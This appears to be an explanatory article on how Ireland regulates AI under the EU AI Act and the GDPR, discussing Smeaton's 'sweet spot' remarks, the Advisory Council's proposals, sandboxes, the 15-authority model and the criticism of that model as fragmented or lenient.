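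Gript does not identify the other part of the world. The United States is the most likely candidate, since several speakers were worried about its approach, though Malcolm Byrne, the chairman, had also criticised China for allowing uses of AI that Europe bans. In either case the mistake would be regulating too little, which fits Smeaton's remark about Europeans and control. But the quoted words could also describe a place that had regulated too much.

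None of Smeaton's quoted remarks deals with the technology companies that have their European headquarters in Ireland. James Geoghegan, a Fine Gael member of the committee, raised the subject, saying that seven of the top 11 companies making large language models were based in the country, many of them in his own constituency, and that Ireland could learn from engaging with them. He also warned against adopting their products in a "wild west manner". Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland told the same hearing he was concerned about the "dominance of Big Tech", according to The Irish Times. Smeaton had complained in 2024 that such companies were deploying AI without understanding it, but he has made no known statement on whether Ireland's dependence on them should affect how it regulates.

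Almost everyone would agree with finding a "sweet spot", so the phrase means little until someone applies it to a particular decision. Ireland does not make most of the big decisions about the AI Act.

### What can Ireland decide for itself?

The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The Irish parliament cannot move a use of AI from one risk tier to another or exempt Irish start-ups from the Act's requirements. It can decide the regulators' funding and staffing, how they help companies comply, and to what extent they can fine public bodies that break the rules.

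Ireland can also try to change the rules in Brussels, which is presumably part of what Smeaton meant by guiding European colleagues. It has more opportunity than usual now because it has held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU since July 2026, and Irish ministers chair most of the meetings where governments negotiate new laws.

In one area, policing, Ireland can choose whether to stay close to Europe. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, it does not automatically take part in EU laws on police and criminal justice. According to the Act's preamble, some of the Act's limits on police use of biometric systems may therefore not bind Ireland. Smeaton's advice, taken literally, would mean following those limits anyway, but he is not known to have discussed the exemption.

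### What did the Advisory Council recommend?

The AI Advisory Council gave more specific advice in February 2025, four months before the hearing. Its collective recommendations are more commercial in tone than Smeaton's own remarks. The Council thought Ireland could stand out for applied AI and "regulatory excellence" and become Europe's preferred base for companies launching or expanding AI products. It wanted to build on the country's history of hosting multinational headquarters, but warned that past success did not guarantee future success.

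Its main proposals on regulation and business were:

- a dedicated Irish AI Office, as a central point of authority across government
- a regulatory sandbox, introduced quickly, with facilities for several sectors at once
- panels of outside experts to speed up decisions on research funding, as at Innovate UK, the British innovation agency
- a change to the EU's Open Data Directive, so that valuable public data could go preferentially to AI companies that are Irish or European or do significant research in Europe

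The last proposal could benefit an American company with a large laboratory in Dublin as well as an Irish start-up. It is also an example of Ireland trying to shape EU rules rather than just apply them.

The Council hoped that Ireland would become known as an "AI-friendly regulatory jurisdiction", but it asked for some new protections too. It recommended that the government consider a law against making deepfakes of people without their consent, and consider whether Irish copyright law is adequate for AI. It also wanted strict conditions on police use of facial recognition.

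Two of Smeaton's colleagues on the Council put its case to the committee on 24 June 2025. Patricia Scanlon said that Ireland must not stand still, and repeatedly stressed that it needed "serious regulatory reforms" and had to avoid a "fragmented response", according to The Irish Times' *How many regulators does it take to completely stifle Ireland’s AI innovation?* (2025). Trinity College Dublin reports that Deirdre Ahern linked her call for a well-resourced AI Office and a sandbox to Ireland's competitiveness. She expected the sandbox to help start-ups in particular, through advice on complying with the Act and reducing risks such as algorithmic bias.

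### How does a sandbox work?

Under the Act, a company and a regulator first agree on a plan for developing and testing a product over a limited period. The regulator supervises the tests, points out risks and explains what the law requires. At the end it writes a report, which the company can use as evidence when it applies for certification. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the tests, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. Small companies normally pay nothing to take part.

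One product that might benefit is a test to help doctors diagnose pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. AI PREMie, a project led by Patricia Maguire, is developing the test, and witnesses at the hearing in June 2025 cited the project as an Irish success, according to the Insight Centre. The test would probably count as high-risk, because it could lead a doctor to miss a serious illness. Its developer would have to show that it worked for women of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, and a small company might not know how much evidence was enough. Learning this during development is much cheaper than learning it after failing a certification, and patients benefit from the same checks.

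The sandbox is probably the closest the Council's advice comes to a sweet spot between regulation and innovation. It keeps the standard the same and lowers the cost of meeting it, but only for companies admitted to it. If a regulator had ten specialists and each could supervise two products a year, it could help only 20 companies a year, however many applied. Ahern therefore had good reason to ask for resources as well as a sandbox.

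### What do the headquarters mean in law?

Ireland matters to the regulation of technology companies mainly because of the GDPR. When a company handles personal data across several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. For Meta, Google, TikTok and many others, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

However, the Irish regulator can be overruled. It must send a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board. All the national regulators sit on the Board, which can impose a binding decision.

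The process can lead to much larger fines. In its 2021 case against WhatsApp, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Regulators elsewhere objected, the Board sided with them on several points, and the final fine was €225 million. Two years later, the Irish regulator did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion, then the largest under the GDPR.

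The AI Act has no equivalent rule giving the lead to the country that hosts a company's headquarters. The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models from Brussels. For most other systems, the authorities in each country supervise what companies sell or use there. Here is how the work would divide for a company with its EU headquarters in Dublin:

| Question | Law | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company lawfully use Europeans' personal data to train a model? | GDPR | Data Protection Commission, Dublin |
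| Did it test a very powerful model for systemic risks? | AI Act | EU AI Office, Brussels |
| Does its software for ranking job applicants meet the high-risk duties when an Irish employer uses it? | AI Act | Irish authorities |
| Does the same software meet them when a French employer uses it? | AI Act | French authorities |

The answers in the last two rows can change if the company built the software on its own general-purpose model, because the EU AI Office has powers over such products too. Once the high-risk duties apply, French authorities that found the software dangerous could restrict it in France without waiting for Irish regulators. They would then notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objected within three months, the other member states would have to take similar action.

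Ireland therefore has much less influence over large AI companies under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Even if the government did everything the Council asked for, it could not fine a developer for testing its general-purpose model badly.

The GDPR gives Ireland some of that influence back. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Data Protection Commission asked it to. Meta went ahead a year later, after giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission took X, Elon Musk's social network, to the High Court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. Both cases concerned models that companies offer around the world. They suggest that the Data Protection Commission, which existed long before the AI Act, may be Ireland's most important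 AI regulator, at least for the biggest companies.

### What has Ireland put in place?

The Irish government published an outline of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill in February 2026. The Bill was to establish the AI Office of Ireland in law and give existing regulators the powers they needed to enforce the EU AI Act. The Bill had evidently become law by 5 August, when the enterprise minister approved the Office's board.

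The Irish Times (2026) described the resulting network of 15 authorities as a "distributed regulatory model" in an editorial five days later. Most of them supervise AI in fields they already know, as the Health Products Regulatory Authority does with medical devices.

The Irish authorities do not yet have much of the Act to enforce, because the duties for listed high-risk uses, which will make up much of their work, are still a year away. The delay gives them time to hire specialists, but until the duties apply, nobody can tell whether fifteen authorities will interpret them consistently.

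### Are there too many regulators?

In the headline of a column on the June 2025 hearing, the Irish Times asked how many regulators it would take to "completely stifle" Irish innovation in AI. A start-up that sold the same software to a bank, a hospital and a railway company would have customers under three different regulators. If each regulator wanted different documents, or understood the Act differently, the start-up would have to pay to comply with the same law three times.

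There is still a good argument for the Irish model. A company that makes heart monitors already deals with the medical devices regulator, which knows far more about heart monitors than a new AI agency would. Putting all the powers in one agency would make compliance simpler for the start-up but give the heart-monitor company a second regulator. Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency, but the country also relies on specialist regulators in some fields.

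Ireland is addressing fragmentation by having the AI Office coordinate the fifteen authorities, which keep their own powers. The Council recommended going further, with a central point of authority and a single AI strategy across all departments. Whether coordination is enough will depend on practical matters, such as whether a company can get a single answer that every regulator accepts.

Smeaton did not address this criticism in his remarks to the committee. He discussed how much regulation Ireland should have and whom it should work with, but Gript does not quote him on how many bodies should enforce the rules. His view would be useful because, as a member of the Office's board, he now shares responsibility for making the system work.

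### Is Ireland too lenient?

Other critics have the opposite worry. In November 2026 music industry witnesses told the committee that people abroad see Ireland as "light touch" on AI regulation because it relies on technology companies. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026), Geoghegan called one spokesman's remarks "fairly charged", and the committee decided to question the Department of Enterprise about the matter.

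This evidence is about Ireland's reputation. The GDPR cases are firmer evidence of its conduct, and they support both sides. Ireland has imposed some of the largest privacy fines in Europe, but in the WhatsApp and Meta cases it did so only after other countries' regulators pushed for a tougher outcome.

The music industry is presumably most interested in how companies use recordings to train their models. Irish regulators have little scope to be lenient on this, because the EU AI Office enforces the Act's copyright duties on model developers. Irish ministers can still favour the companies when they negotiate EU laws or decide on national copyright law. The accusation is therefore more serious for the government than for its regulators.

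Paul Murphy, a People Before Profit member of parliament, objected to the government putting the AI Office under the Department of Enterprise. Videoparlament's *Paul Murphy* titles his speech "AI office under Enterprise is a dangerous gamble". The department is responsible for promoting business, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting companies that bring jobs and tax revenue to Ireland. Murphy also complained that the government had squeezed a substantial debate into two hours when it belonged in a committee room.

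The Act offers some protection because it requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Data Protection Commission and the Central Bank also make their own decisions. But legal independence protects a regulator less if it depends on a reluctant government for staff, and Murphy's concern is reasonable because the AI Office must promote AI as well as coordinate enforcement.

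The Oireachtas committee has faced a similar suspicion. In October, while the committee was finalising its third interim report, Brennan (2026) reported an allegation that members had sought to water down a report on artificial intelligence.

Smeaton's position partly answers this criticism. A country that stayed close to its European partners on regulation could not also compete with them by enforcing the rules weakly. He also seems to have thought that Ireland should respect the European preference for control. But he is not known to have commented on the pressure that comes from hosting the companies, which is what worries the critics. His advice only implies that Ireland should follow Europe if doing so conflicted with keeping a large employer happy.

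### Is it a false choice?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, rejects the idea that a country must choose between innovation and regulation. Byrne agrees, at least in principle. When the committee published its first report, Byrne wrote that the two are "not mutually exclusive, but in fact, complementary", and that clear guardrails are a critical part of developing new goods and services.

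By speaking of a sweet spot, Smeaton seems to assume the trade-off that the civil liberties group denies, but the two views can be reconciled. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic tool that nobody independent has checked, so without regulation the developer may sell nothing. One good check creates a market, but five overlapping checks might bankrupt the developer first. Regulation helps innovation up to a point and then starts to hurt it, and the sweet spot is that point. Until Ireland reaches it, the civil liberties group is right that the country can have more regulation and more innovation, but beyond it the people who complain about too many regulators are right.

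The disagreement is largely about which side of that point Ireland is on. In the remarks Gript quotes, Smeaton did not tell the committee whether he thought Ireland had too much or too little regulation.

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, the state's human rights body, raises an objection that is harder to reconcile with Smeaton's position. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, told the committee that Ireland's approach must respect human rights and equality, not just serve competitiveness and innovation. The Commission also warned against an "anti-regulation discourse" that would strip away fundamental rights for corporate profits, according to its *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*.

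On this view, some protections should not be weighed against innovation. If a system for allocating welfare payments discriminates against disabled people, the government should not tolerate it just because the supplier is a promising Irish company. The AI Act partly follows this principle by banning some practices whatever their commercial value. Most of its other rules do involve a balance, including the exemptions for smaller companies and the decision to delay the duties for high-risk systems.

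In the quoted remarks, Smeaton bases his own case for regulation on what Europeans want or will accept. That is a reasonable argument in a democracy, but it protects people less than an argument based on rights, because public opinion can change and a majority may not mind a system that harms only a small group. The contrast between Europe and other places is also not sharp, since California has a privacy law. His praise in 2024 for the Act's rules on training data suggests that he also cared about fairness to the people affected, but he did not describe those rules in terms of rights.
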